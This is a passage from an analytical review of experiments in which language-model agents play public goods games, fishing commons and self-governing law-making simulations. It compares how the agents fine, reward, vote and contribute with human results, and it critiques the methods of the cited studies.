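GPT-4o-mini's losses are the most puzzling. None of its agents ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so none was a free-rider by the paper's definition, and they gave at least 15 in 83 percent of decisions. Yet they seem to have lost 7.5 tokens per round to fines, nearly as much as people lost in the first round of Gürerk's experiment. The agents may have punished small shortfalls very harshly or punished members who gave more than the punisher did, but the averages don't show which.

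These estimates are somewhat uncertain. For o3-mini at medium effort, the total earnings the researchers list for the whole game work out to 42.92 per round, not 41.47, which would reduce the loss from 5.2 tokens to 3.7. The calculation also assumes that every reward reached its target. If one didn't, such as when an agent addressed it to a label that did not exist, that token might have been lost too. The researchers report the ratio of punishments to rewards but not the number of each. Anyone who reruns SanctSim, the code they released for the experiment, could count them.

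### Why agents preferred rewards

Every model used more rewards than punishments, while people in the 2006 experiment did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt whether language models understand deterrence. They suggest the models may favor positive interactions, which could make their cooperation less stable over time.

That may be right, but the ratio of punishments to rewards is weak evidence for it, because the ratio depends on how many rewards agents give as well as how willing they are to punish. According to the estimates above, Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini at low effort used about the same number of punishment tokens per member, but their ratios were 0.06 and 0.22. If the ratios count tokens, each Llama agent must have given about 18 reward tokens per round in addition to its punishment tokens, nearly its whole second-stage budget. These rewards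 did not increase the group's total payoff.

Agents also had few free-riders to punish. The standard models' groups had none. There were many among o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini agents at high effort, but most of them seem to have been in the sanction-free institution, where other agents could not fine them. People in the early rounds of the 2006 experiment shared the sanctioning institution with members who contributed much less, so they had more opportunities to punish.

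The Llama-3.3-70B agent described in the paper seemed to understand what punishment was for. In round 13 it called the unused power to sanction crucial for dealing with any free-riding that might emerge. Later it planned to reward everyone who had contributed fully and to consider punishing any agent that had not. But it never met a free-rider, so it is unclear whether it would have carried out the threat.

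Fear of retaliation may also have encouraged rewards. GPT-4o found a wish to avoid retaliation in 30.8 percent of the cooperative models' explanations for their sanctions. This fear was mostly misplaced because agents could not tell who had punished them, although people in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment took revenge under similar anonymity.

Deterrence requires that a member who free-rides in the sanctioning institution gets fined, stays, and then contributes more. Among the agents running standard models, no free-rider there was ever fined. The o1-mini agent that lost 57 tokens in round 1 was free to leave, and it spent the next several rounds contributing nothing in the group without sanctions.

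## October 2025 to September 2026: agents that write and enforce their own rules

The agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment could choose between two institutions but could not change the rules of either. From October 2025, other researchers let agents propose rules and vote on them. The agents wrote many rules, including penalties, but often didn't specify who would carry out the penalties. When computer code enforced the rules, more groups survived, but only while there was enough for everyone.

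### A lake with no stated payoffs

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishing commons in which the prompts don't explain how effort turns into fish or how fast the fish grow back, so agents have to discover this for themselves. The prompts do state that agents must eat a certain amount of fish each day and will die if their payoff falls below zero. Agents can also see the others' fishing effort and earnings.

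Each agent picks an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is that effort multiplied by the number of fish in the lake and by a constant for fishing efficiency. If R fish remain after everyone has fished, the next round starts with

R + r × R × (1 − R/K) fish,

where K is the most the lake can hold (300 fish) and r is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. With 150 fish left, the lake gains 45 at the "rich" growth rate of 0.6 but only 15 at the "harsh" rate of 0.2. Divided among ten agents, that is 4.5 or 1.5 fish each. A full lake does not grow at all, so leaving it untouched gains nothing, and agents that fish too little starve.

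After fishing, each agent sees a summary of what a few randomly chosen others did and may punish one of them. It then updates its personal strategy, proposes a policy for the community and votes on everyone's proposals. The winning proposal goes into every agent's prompt for the next round. No program checks whether anyone has broken the policy, so the agents decide what counts as a violation.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the design on simple agents that follow numerical rules without a language model. These agents inspect a random neighbor with some probability and may fine it if its catch exceeds the group norm, which is the median of the limits that members proposed. They also tend to copy the strategies of agents that earn more. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, these groups depleted the lake faster. For language-model agents, social learning only means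 that they see how others are doing and can draw their own conclusions, with no formula for copying strategies.

Each round, an agent's wealth rises by its catch and falls by the food it eats, by γ if it punished someone, and by β if someone punished it. The researchers describe punishment as costly to the punisher, but their list of parameters sets γ at 0 and β at 10. If the language-model runs used the same values, punishing didn't reduce the punisher's wealth, so agents had no reason to leave punishment to others.

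### How long the groups lasted

The researchers tested seven models in groups whose agents began all altruistic, all selfish or half of each. An altruistic agent might start with the strategy "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

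| Model | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer from altruistic starts | Often reached 50 rounds, especially from selfish starts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer from altruistic starts | Usually lasted about 30 rounds, whatever the start |
| Smaller models | Collapsed early, whatever the start | Tended to last longer from selfish starts; altruistic groups sometimes starved |

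In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted significantly longer than any other model's. Differences in the harsh lake were smaller, and only GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from each other.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had never contributed to the pot in Li and Shirado's public goods game. It may have succeeded here because it understood the lake better, rather than because it was more willing to cooperate. The prompts asked for only a number or a short policy, with no explanation, so standard models, unlike R1, could not reason before answering.

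The example policies that Gupta and colleagues print from the rich lake are consistent with this. Both R1 and GPT-4o agents began by recommending full effort. The R1 policy fell to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o policy recommended 0.9 or lower at round 10, 0.8 at round 20 and 0.6 at round 30. By round 40, the R1 policy also called for villagers to pay part of their earnings into a common fund, although the game gave them no way to do so.

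To find out what kept groups going, the researchers removed the vote, the information about others' success (social learning), or both, for three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only social learning 17.6, and those with only the vote 27.1. The average across all versions was 21.0, so groups with both lasted about 23 rounds if each version had the same number of runs. Seeing who was earning the most therefore seems to have hurt these groups overall once they had a shared policy. This was not true of every model, since GPT-4o groups with only the vote lasted 16.7 rounds.

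Gupta and colleagues never tested the language-model groups without punishment. Their results suggest that an agreed policy helps, but don't show whether fines made the agents follow it.

### A rule found by search and a rule reached by vote

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that a search program found for them. One of their three test games was a public goods game for six agents running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In each of 40 rounds, players received 10 tokens and the game multiplied the pot by 1.5. Players could fine one another at the usual three-to-one rate. The game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so players' relative wealth mattered as well as their total wealth.

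A constitution in this experiment is a list of rules in every player's prompt. Some groups had none. Others started with a blank one, and every ten rounds each player could propose up to two amendments, which the group decided on by majority vote. The remaining groups received a finished constitution from the search program, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote candidate rules, building on those that scored well in simulated games.

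Both methods produced rules against giving too little:

| Origin | Rule | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Search | If a player gave less than 10 tokens, spend one token to punish that player, up to one token per round | The players, using an action the game provides |
| Deliberation | Everyone must contribute between 1 and 10 percent of their wealth, and shortfalls are "automatically adjusted" | Nobody |

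The deliberated rule reads as though a computer or an official would collect the missing tokens, but the simulation had no way to do this. Players could only read the rule and decide whether to obey it.

Niranjani and colleagues ran 30 deliberating groups, ten in each of three games. No group proposed that members pay to punish one another, while 29 adopted penalties that some authority would impose. The trading game had no action for punishing anyone, and in the third game, where teams gathered resources on a grid, agents could attack and steal but had no ordinary fines. Only the ten public goods groups could have adopted the rule that the search found, which makes the count of zero out of 30 less striking.

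The search constitution produced much better results in the public goods game:

| Constitution | Overall score | Wealth score | Implied punishment tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 0.479 | About 45 |
| Deliberated | 0.376 | 0.557 | About 28 |
| Found by search | 0.472 | 0.744 | About 0 |

The wealth score compares players' average wealth with what they would have earned by contributing everything for all 40 rounds. Eliminated players stop earning, so even a group that always contributes everything scores 0.75. The groups with the search constitution scored very close to 0.75.

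The last column is calculated from the published scores, and it contradicts Niranjani and colleagues' report that no public goods group spent anything on punishment. Their overall score is half the wealth score, plus 0.1 for the two survivors, minus a fifth of the share of tokens spent on punishment. Without punishment, groups with no constitution would have averaged 0.339, not the published 0.336.

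Another set of runs confirms that small gap, which could otherwise look like rounding. With the multiplier lowered to 1, contributing only moved tokens between players, so every group should have had a wealth score of 0.75 unless punishment destroyed tokens. Groups without a constitution averaged 0.654 and deliberating groups 0.731. In all 20 of these runs, the missing wealth matches the amount of punishment implied by the overall score.

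### Were the groups reluctant to punish?

Nearly all the deliberating groups legislated penalties for their members but didn't make any member responsible for imposing them. Niranjani and colleagues explain the missing rule by saying that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate sanctions on its own members. The evidence fits this explanation poorly, because the groups did legislate such sanctions. If the calculation above is right, players were also willing to punish, since they fined one another without any rule requiring it.

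The wording of the prompts could be a simpler explanation. The instructions for the search program described the punish action and what players gave up to use it. The amendment prompt told players to review their society's constitution and consider why members were being eliminated, but didn't mention that they could punish. A model asked to amend a constitution may well imitate real ones, which can rely on courts and officials that already exist. The researchers also disabled debate, so players couldn't ask who would enforce a proposal before voting on it. The researchers could test their explanation by repeating the experiment with the punish action described in the amendment prompt, and with more than one model.

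They also attribute much of the difference in results to the punishment rule. The threat of punishment may have deterred players from giving less, but players with the search constitution hardly ever punished anyone. That constitution's first rule was that everyone contribute 10 tokens each round, and players may just have followed it. Deliberating groups played the first ten rounds without rules, then often adopted ones that called for much smaller contributions.

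In a further test, the multiplier was 0.75, so every contribution lost a quarter of its value. Players with the search constitution followed it literally and kept contributing. They had the lowest overall score, 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups without a constitution and 0.536 for deliberating groups.

### Laws that run as code

Rehm's GovSim-SelfGovern lets agents impose the penalties they write. Five agents share a version of the 2024 GovSim fishery and write their laws as Python programs. After fishing and discussing the results, any agent can propose a short program that changes catch limits, moves fish between members' accounts and a common treasury, sets the penalty for overfishing or removes a member. A sandbox, a separate copy of the game, shows what the program would do. If the program fails or breaks the game's basic rules, such as by creating fish out of nothing, the agent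 that wrote it gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it.

The agents then vote after reading a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it. No agent has to pay for enforcement, so the second-order dilemma disappears.

Rehm tested eight models in three environments, with and without the power to make laws. Each agent needs 7 fish per round, or 35 for the group, and starves if it cannot cover a shortfall from savings. The last two columns show how many of 40 groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Members removed by law don't count as having starved.

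| Environment | Sustainable catch per round | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The 22.5-point gain under abundance is nine more surviving groups out of 40. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). The gain also depends heavily on the model. The number of surviving groups rose from zero to four out of five for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4.

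Under fatal scarcity, the sustainable catch feeds only four of the five agents, so a group without reserves can prevent starvation only by removing someone. Agents recognized this and often proposed removals, but they rarely passed them. Of the 118 proposed laws whose listed effects included removing at least one named member, two passed. Most of the 118 would have removed two or more of the five voters.

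Two changes each raised the survival rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5 percent. The first was turning on extended reasoning, which made agents more willing to pass laws of all kinds. This helped partly because agents became more willing to exclude one another, and all 11 surviving groups survived by removing members. The second was starting the group with 100 fish in its treasury. Ten of the 11 groups that survived with this change kept all five members.

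### Votes on removing a member

Rehm also tested how wording affects these votes. In 5,760 separate ballots, agents voted on the same law, which removed one named member, either the voter or somebody else. Most of the prompts began with one or two added notes. The table shows how four of these notes changed the share of votes in favor, averaged over all three levels of scarcity:

| Note at the start of the prompt | Removing another member | Removing oneself |
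|---|---|---|
| You have a duty to the community | +6 points | +36 points |
| Act in your own interest | +13 points | −14 points |
| The removed member will not survive | −10 points | −7 points |
| Removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning | −28 points | −10 points |

Under fatal scarcity, 34 percent of agents without a note voted to remove themselves, compared with 91 percent of those given the note about duty and 2.5 percent of those given the note about self-interest. Whatever the note, agents reported on more than 90 percent of ballots that the decision had a moral cost.

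Agents objected more to a missing procedure than to a colleague's death, but they may simply have been following instructions, since the note about due process stated a requirement that the law plainly failed to meet. The member facing removal had also done nothing wrong. Removing someone because food is short is rationing rather than punishment, so these votes provide little evidence of whether agents would expel a member who overfished.

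Agents' votes also depended on which effects the ballot listed. In another test, Rehm took a law from one of the games and varied when its removal clause would take effect. Agents approved the law 8.3 percent of the time when the ballot named the agent to be removed, and 54.7 percent of the time when the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot therefore named nobody. At least two-thirds of voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most knew what they were approving.

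### Testing a model together with its institution

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper that Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues from this kind of work that researchers should test each model within the institution where it will operate. Developers usually test whether a single model responds well to people, but the paper argues that well-behaved models can still overuse a shared resource or punish one another into poverty. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues propose varying the resource, the mix of models, how rules are enforced and how members can repair a mistake.

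They distinguish a sanction, such as a fine of three tokens, from the institutional functions that make it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. The institution determines whether the recipient knows what the fine was for, accepts the punisher's right to impose it and can get it reversed if it was a mistake.

The heavily fined o1-mini agent in the 2025 public goods experiment was not told why it had been punished and could not appeal. It might well have kept contributing if its group had been able to explain or undo a fine. The authors are not asking for more punishment.

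Testing on this scale is expensive, as they acknowledge. Rehm tested eight models in three environments with five repetitions each, which took 120 runs with laws and another 120 without, even though every group ran on a single model.

The strongest objection is that no institution can make up for selfish members. It comes from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the position paper. A rule can only respond to differences that can be detected. Suppose two companies' agents build software together. A contract can require both to contribute, but if effort cannot be measured, each agent still gains by doing mediocre work. The researchers prove that the group then loses some welfare under any rule available to it.

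The proof assumes that every available rule leaves some situations in which self-interested agents won't choose the best outcome for the group, and the loss follows almost immediately from this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for software, where quality is hard to observe, but less so for the public goods games described earlier, where everyone can see each contribution and a large enough automatic fine would make free-riding unprofitable.

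Huang and colleagues' remedy is to build agents that maximize their own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. In the seven-player game from the first section, contributing a token lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.77 and raises the group's total by 0.6, so an agent with λ above about 1.29 would contribute without the threat of fines. In their own experiments, which included the GovSim fishery, prosocial agents kept the resource going longer than selfish ones under every type of contract they tried.

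A sanction works only if the agent responds to it. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a simulated society imposed 57 sanctions for crimes, 54 of them on a single agent called Anchor, which carried on regardless. This is only one agent in one simulation, but it is not obvious that a clearer explanation or a fairer procedure would have stopped Anchor.

These objections show limits to what institutions can achieve, but they don't make it safe to test models alone. Huang and colleagues concede that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify one another's dispositions, and providing that verification would be a job for an institution.

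## Summer 2026: tests against human data

In June and August 2026, two researchers working separately each had language models play a public goods game with and without fines, then compared both versions with people's results. None of the experiments described so far had done this. Both researchers used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Being able to fine one another did not make these agents contribute more overall, and it often made them contribute less.

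### Like people at the start, unlike them at the end

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a set of five games with published human results for comparison. One is a public goods game in which four agents each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds, with a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. In the version with fines, an agent can spend up to 10 points on fining each of the others, and each point spent removes 3 from the agent fined. The paper tested 12 models, and 11 completed enough runs of this game to analyze.

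An ordinary significance test cannot show that a model behaves like people, because failing to find a difference may only mean that there were too few runs. Bin Tareaf therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence of similarity. Bin Tareaf first set the largest difference that would count as unimportant at 10 percent of the endowment, or 2 points out of 20. A model matched people only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference fell within that margin. People give about 50 percent of their endowment in round 1 and 15 percent in round 10, so a model had to reliably average between 40 and 60 percent in round 1 and between 5 and 25 percent in round 10.

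Eight of the 11 models passed in round 1. None passed in round 10. These are the average contributions without fines, as percentages of the endowment:

| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | 89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 99 |
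| Phi-3-mini | 53 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 97 |

Passing in round 1 is limited evidence that a model behaves like people. Half is an obvious amount to give when a player knows nothing about the others, and Qwen3-14B gave exactly half in every run. When people give 50 percent on average, some usually give everything and others give nothing, but the test compares only averages.

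The later rounds are more revealing because people's contributions decline, while most of the models' contributions rose. The setup did not prevent a decline. When Bin Tareaf replaced the language models with a simple program that adjusts its contribution to what others gave, contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent.

### Fines that used up the gains from cooperation

With fines available, final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The largest fall was 53 percent of the 20-point endowment, or nearly 11 points. The two missing models appear to be Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

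Most of the other models punished a great deal. The median model bought punishment in 97 percent of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Each point spent destroys four, so at that rate fines take 10 points a round from the average member. Full cooperation raises each member's earnings by only 12 points, from 20 to 32, so a group fining at this rate would lose most of that gain even if every member contributed everything.

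Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Bin Tareaf concludes that agents understand that they can punish, but that groups respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The correlation does not establish this, because falling contributions may have led agents to fine one another more, or some models may be erratic in both decisions. The two models that never punished don't help distinguish these explanations, because they gave a fixed amount in the basic game too and might have done so under any rules. An experimenter could test the conclusion better by imposing identical fines on low contributors in every model's groups and seeing which models then give more.

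Most of the models also had little room to improve. In the game without fines, eight of the 11 were contributing at least 78 percent of the endowment by the end. Human groups usually have a free-riding problem by round 10, and fines help to solve it. Most of the model groups had no such problem, so fines could raise their contributions only a little but could lower them a lot. This does not explain a fall of 53 points, but it makes the other models' lack of improvement much less surprising.

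### Six sizes of one model

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so differences between companies cannot explain differences between sizes. The rules were the same as in SILICA. The human data came from 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, one of the 16 cities where Herrmann and colleagues ran their experiment.

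Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, wording and technical settings in the game without fines, and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the distribution of agents' contributions with the human one. This distance is the largest difference, at any contribution level, between the share of people who gave that amount or less and the share of agents who did. Zero means that the distributions are identical. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size, so the two shares typically differed by 40 percentage points or more at some contribution level.

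Copies of one model tend to contribute similar amounts, while a human group mixes free-riders, generous members and people who follow the others. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, only widened the spread around that one amount. The models' average contributions also moved in the wrong direction, rising slightly at every size, while contributions in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

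Teo then added fines. For four of the sizes, the prompts described the same fine in four different ways, as a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". These are the average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens:

| Model size | No fines | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | – | – | – |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
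| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | – | – | – |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

People give about 12 tokens more in the final round when they can fine one another. In Teo's main comparison, which uses the "deduction" figures, the models gave between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less.

No label consistently produced the highest or lowest contributions, and Teo infers that the cost of the sanction lowered contributions, not the word for it. The results do show that the harsh word "punishment" wasn't to blame, but wording still affected how much the models gave. The 14B model gave 10.70 tokens under "punishment" and 5.92 under "points", a gap more than twice the loss in that model's main comparison. Contributions were lower with fines in 15 of the 16 combinations of size and label. The exception was the 7B model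 with "fees", which gave slightly more than it did without fines. Fines fairly consistently failed to raise contributions, but the size of the loss varied.

Fines may not have helped because agents did not know about them when deciding how much to contribute. The prompts asking for a contribution, reproduced in Teo's appendix, do not mention that fines may follow. If agents saw nothing else, they could not have anticipated a fine, so the threat of one could not have deterred them. At most, they could have noticed that their earnings were lower than expected. In Zurich, by contrast, people gave more as soon as the rules allowed punishment.

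St. Gallen is also only one possible benchmark. Average contributions in Athens and Riyadh were slightly lower with punishment than without it, much like those of Teo's models. But these cities look unusual beside the larger experiment in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and Rand, 2025), in which 7,100 people played under 360 sets of conditions. Punishment consistently raised contributions, while its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent reduction. By this standard, agents that lower their earnings by fining one another are acting as people sometimes do, but it is unusual for them to do so without contributing more.

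### Whom the models fined

To find out whether agents fined free-riders or contributors, Teo calculated a targeting slope, which measures how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it had contributed. The slope is negative when fines fall mainly on low contributors. A positive slope means that generous agents attracted more fines, which suggests antisocial punishment. (It is not an exact measure, because it ignores how much the punisher gave.)

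| Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting slope, round 1 | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.01 | −0.54 | 1.04 | −0.30 |
| Targeting slope, all rounds | 0.07 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Correlation between fines received and fines given next round | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A slope of 0.62 gives agents a strong reason not to contribute. Without fines, contributing a token costs an agent 0.6 tokens, because it gets 0.4 back. If the slope counts punishment points, each extra token a 1.5B agent contributed also brought it 0.62 more points, which removed almost 1.9 tokens. Contributing a token then cost about 2.5 tokens in total, about four times as much as without fines.

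But antisocial punishment does not explain the whole pattern. The 3B model fined high and low contributors about equally, yet its contributions fell the most in the main comparison. The 32B model mostly fined low contributors, as people in St. Gallen did, and still gained nothing.

People who punish contributors are often taking revenge for earlier fines. The correlations in the last row of the table test whether the models do the same, and all are close to zero. Teo concludes that the models do not retaliate. But the punishment prompt, as printed, lists only each member's contribution in the current round, not the fines the agent has received. Agents could hardly take revenge for fines they did not know about, so the correlations are little evidence of whether these models are vengeful. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt did include a record of earlier fines,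 an o1-mini agent was still citing its first-round losses several rounds later.

Round 1 provides better evidence because nobody has been fined yet, so revenge is impossible. In that round, the 1.5B and 14B models fined high contributors more heavily than low contributors. Teo describes this as a reflex to target whoever stands out. The 7B model does not fit this description, since it fined low contributors more heavily in round 1 but high contributors more heavily over the whole game.

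Some of the punishment data is also missing. Agents answered in free text, and when the program could not find a number in an answer, it recorded a fine of zero. Actual punishment may therefore have been higher than the records show. False zeros scattered at random would also pull the slopes and correlations toward zero, so Teo is too optimistic in arguing that the problem barely affects them because they are relative measures. The false zeros could turn a negative slope into a positive one only if the program failed more often on fines against low contributors. Teo also reports that the slopes varied considerably with the wording and treats them as a secondary finding that needs replication.

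### Remembering a game or working it out

Public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas appear in many textbooks and papers, so a language model's training data probably describes them many times. Teo argues that the models recognize the type of game, retrieve a way of playing that their training associates with it, and stick to it, rather than working out what to do from the payoffs and what has happened so far. If this is right, it could explain why adding fines did not help, since fines change the payoffs and the agents would not be using the payoffs to decide.

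Teo's main evidence comes from the 32B model. When told what the others would give, the model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when told it was in the final round, it still gave its usual amount at four of five temperature settings, although nobody could respond to free-riding any more. Teo concludes that the model reacts to the general type of game but not to its own position in it. The test can't distinguish this from the possibility that the model favors cooperation and therefore keeps giving in the last round.

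Changing the payoffs makes the test better, because a model that relies on memory can then make different choices from one that calculates. Bin Tareaf did this with an ultimatum game over 100 points. Rejecting an offer normally earns nothing, but in the altered version it earned 40 points, so a player who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40. Each model responded to the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

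Only one of the 12 models, R1-Distill, put its cutoff in the right place. It is a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and it was the only reasoning model in the set. It rejected more than 95 percent of offers between 10 and 37 points and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two other models moved their cutoff part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no clear cutoff.

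Qwen3-32B is the best example of apparent retrieval. In the altered game, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, although it would have earned more by rejecting them. People playing the ordinary game typically have a cutoff near a third of the total. The model also seemed to retrieve the usual ending of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a version where cooperating always earned more, it cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 percent of final rounds.

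Other models' choices seemed to reflect neither memory nor calculation. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40. A researcher looking only at average behavior could easily mistake such indifference for a preference.

Individual words can also trigger cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested three models of 32 to 72 billion parameters in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma lasting 50 rounds. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and all three cooperated every time. When the researchers disguised the game and renamed the options from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent. Changing the payoffs while keeping the original words had almost no effect.

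The models did not calculate well even without the familiar words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also gave them 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels. The best model's choices came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of these games, and Llama-3-70B's did in none.

The retrieval explanation has trouble explaining the punishment results. The best-known finding about fines in public goods games is that they raise contributions, so a model that reproduced the literature would contribute more when fines were possible. Instead, the models raised their contributions where people's decline and often lowered them where people's rise. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing a result and acting it out are different abilities. In its tests, models predicted the direction of effects from 30 classic human experiments, and agents running on the same models then took part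 in simulations of those experiments. The best scores were 0.847 for predicting and 0.453 for simulating. A model may therefore know that fines raise contributions among people and still not behave like someone who expects to be fined.

Bin Tareaf found two more reasons for caution. Whether a model could name the experiment when asked did not predict how it played. And in a game where 24 agents try to agree on a name, some of what looked like retrieval from memory came from the prompt, which showed every agent the list of names in the same order. With that shared order, six models reached agreement as soon as the rules could detect it, at 50 interactions. When each agent got its own shuffled list, five of the six still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 interactions.

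The evidence that small models often fail to calculate from the payoffs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they instead retrieve a remembered way of playing. Even the first claim is an inference for fines, because Bin Tareaf describes altered payoffs for SILICA's other four games but not for the public goods game.

### Changes that should make no difference

A player that worked everything out from the rules would act the same however the prompt was laid out. To test whether language models do, Bin Tareaf changed one feature of the prompt at a time. Changes that added or removed content, such as a selfish personality or a moral description of the options, altered behavior significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes that presented the same information in a different form did so in 8 of 71.

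A few of those eight effects were very large. Reversing the order of the two options in the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 40. Putting the agent's personality in a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to the public good by 21 percent of the endowment.

These effects don't fit the retrieval explanation very well either. A reordered prisoner's dilemma is just as recognizable, so a model that had memorized how to play it should make the same choice. A simpler explanation is that models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Such a tendency also makes the ordering problem in Li and Shirado's experiments look more serious, since the cooperative choice always came first there.

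Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, which changes the task as well as the layout, lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Li and Shirado similarly found that GPT-4o gave less when it had to write out its reasoning.

Other researchers report similar sensitivity. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) finds that changing the description of a prisoner's dilemma or the format of its history can change how often models cooperate. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added rules of behavior to agents' prompts in a public goods game. Different wordings of one rule, a dislike of inequality, could raise or lower contributions, and the sentence's position in the prompt sometimes mattered too. An experiment that uses a single wording for its fines may therefore be measuring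 the effect of the wording as much as the effect of the fines.

### What small models can reveal about larger ones

All the models in both studies had 32 billion parameters or fewer. Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, and R1-Distill completed only one run of the public goods game, too few to report. Neither study therefore shows how reasoning models respond to fines. Bin Tareaf rates the punishment finding as exploratory, the lowest of SILICA's three grades. In newer results, at least one model trained to play in groups contributes more when others can punish it, so the failure is not universal.

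Larger models play other games differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models with random letters as option labels, in random order, so neither the word "cooperate" nor the order of the options could bias the results. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of ten-round games and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. The leading models had only one trial per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

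Gemini's sudden change in round 10 is what you would expect if it had worked out that nobody can retaliate after the last round. Teo suggests that larger models may be able to reason backward from the end of a game. But Qwen3-32B also defected in some final rounds of an altered game where defecting lost it points, so defecting at the end can be a habit. Testing Gemini in that game would help show whether it was reasoning backward.

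Using identical agents also makes it harder to match human groups. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, simulated 250 public goods games that people had played under 40 sets of rules, and compared the simulated groups' earnings with those of the human groups. On their scale, 0 is no better than an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as another sample of people would come. Agents without a personal description scored −1.0. The score rose to 65.5 when each agent received one trait from an earlier human player's record: how sharply that person cut contributions after others behaved badly.

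This suggests that Teo's agents differed from people partly because the agents were all alike. The score combines games with and without punishment, so it does not show that varied agents would respond to fines as people do.

### Why agents could still contribute so much in 2025

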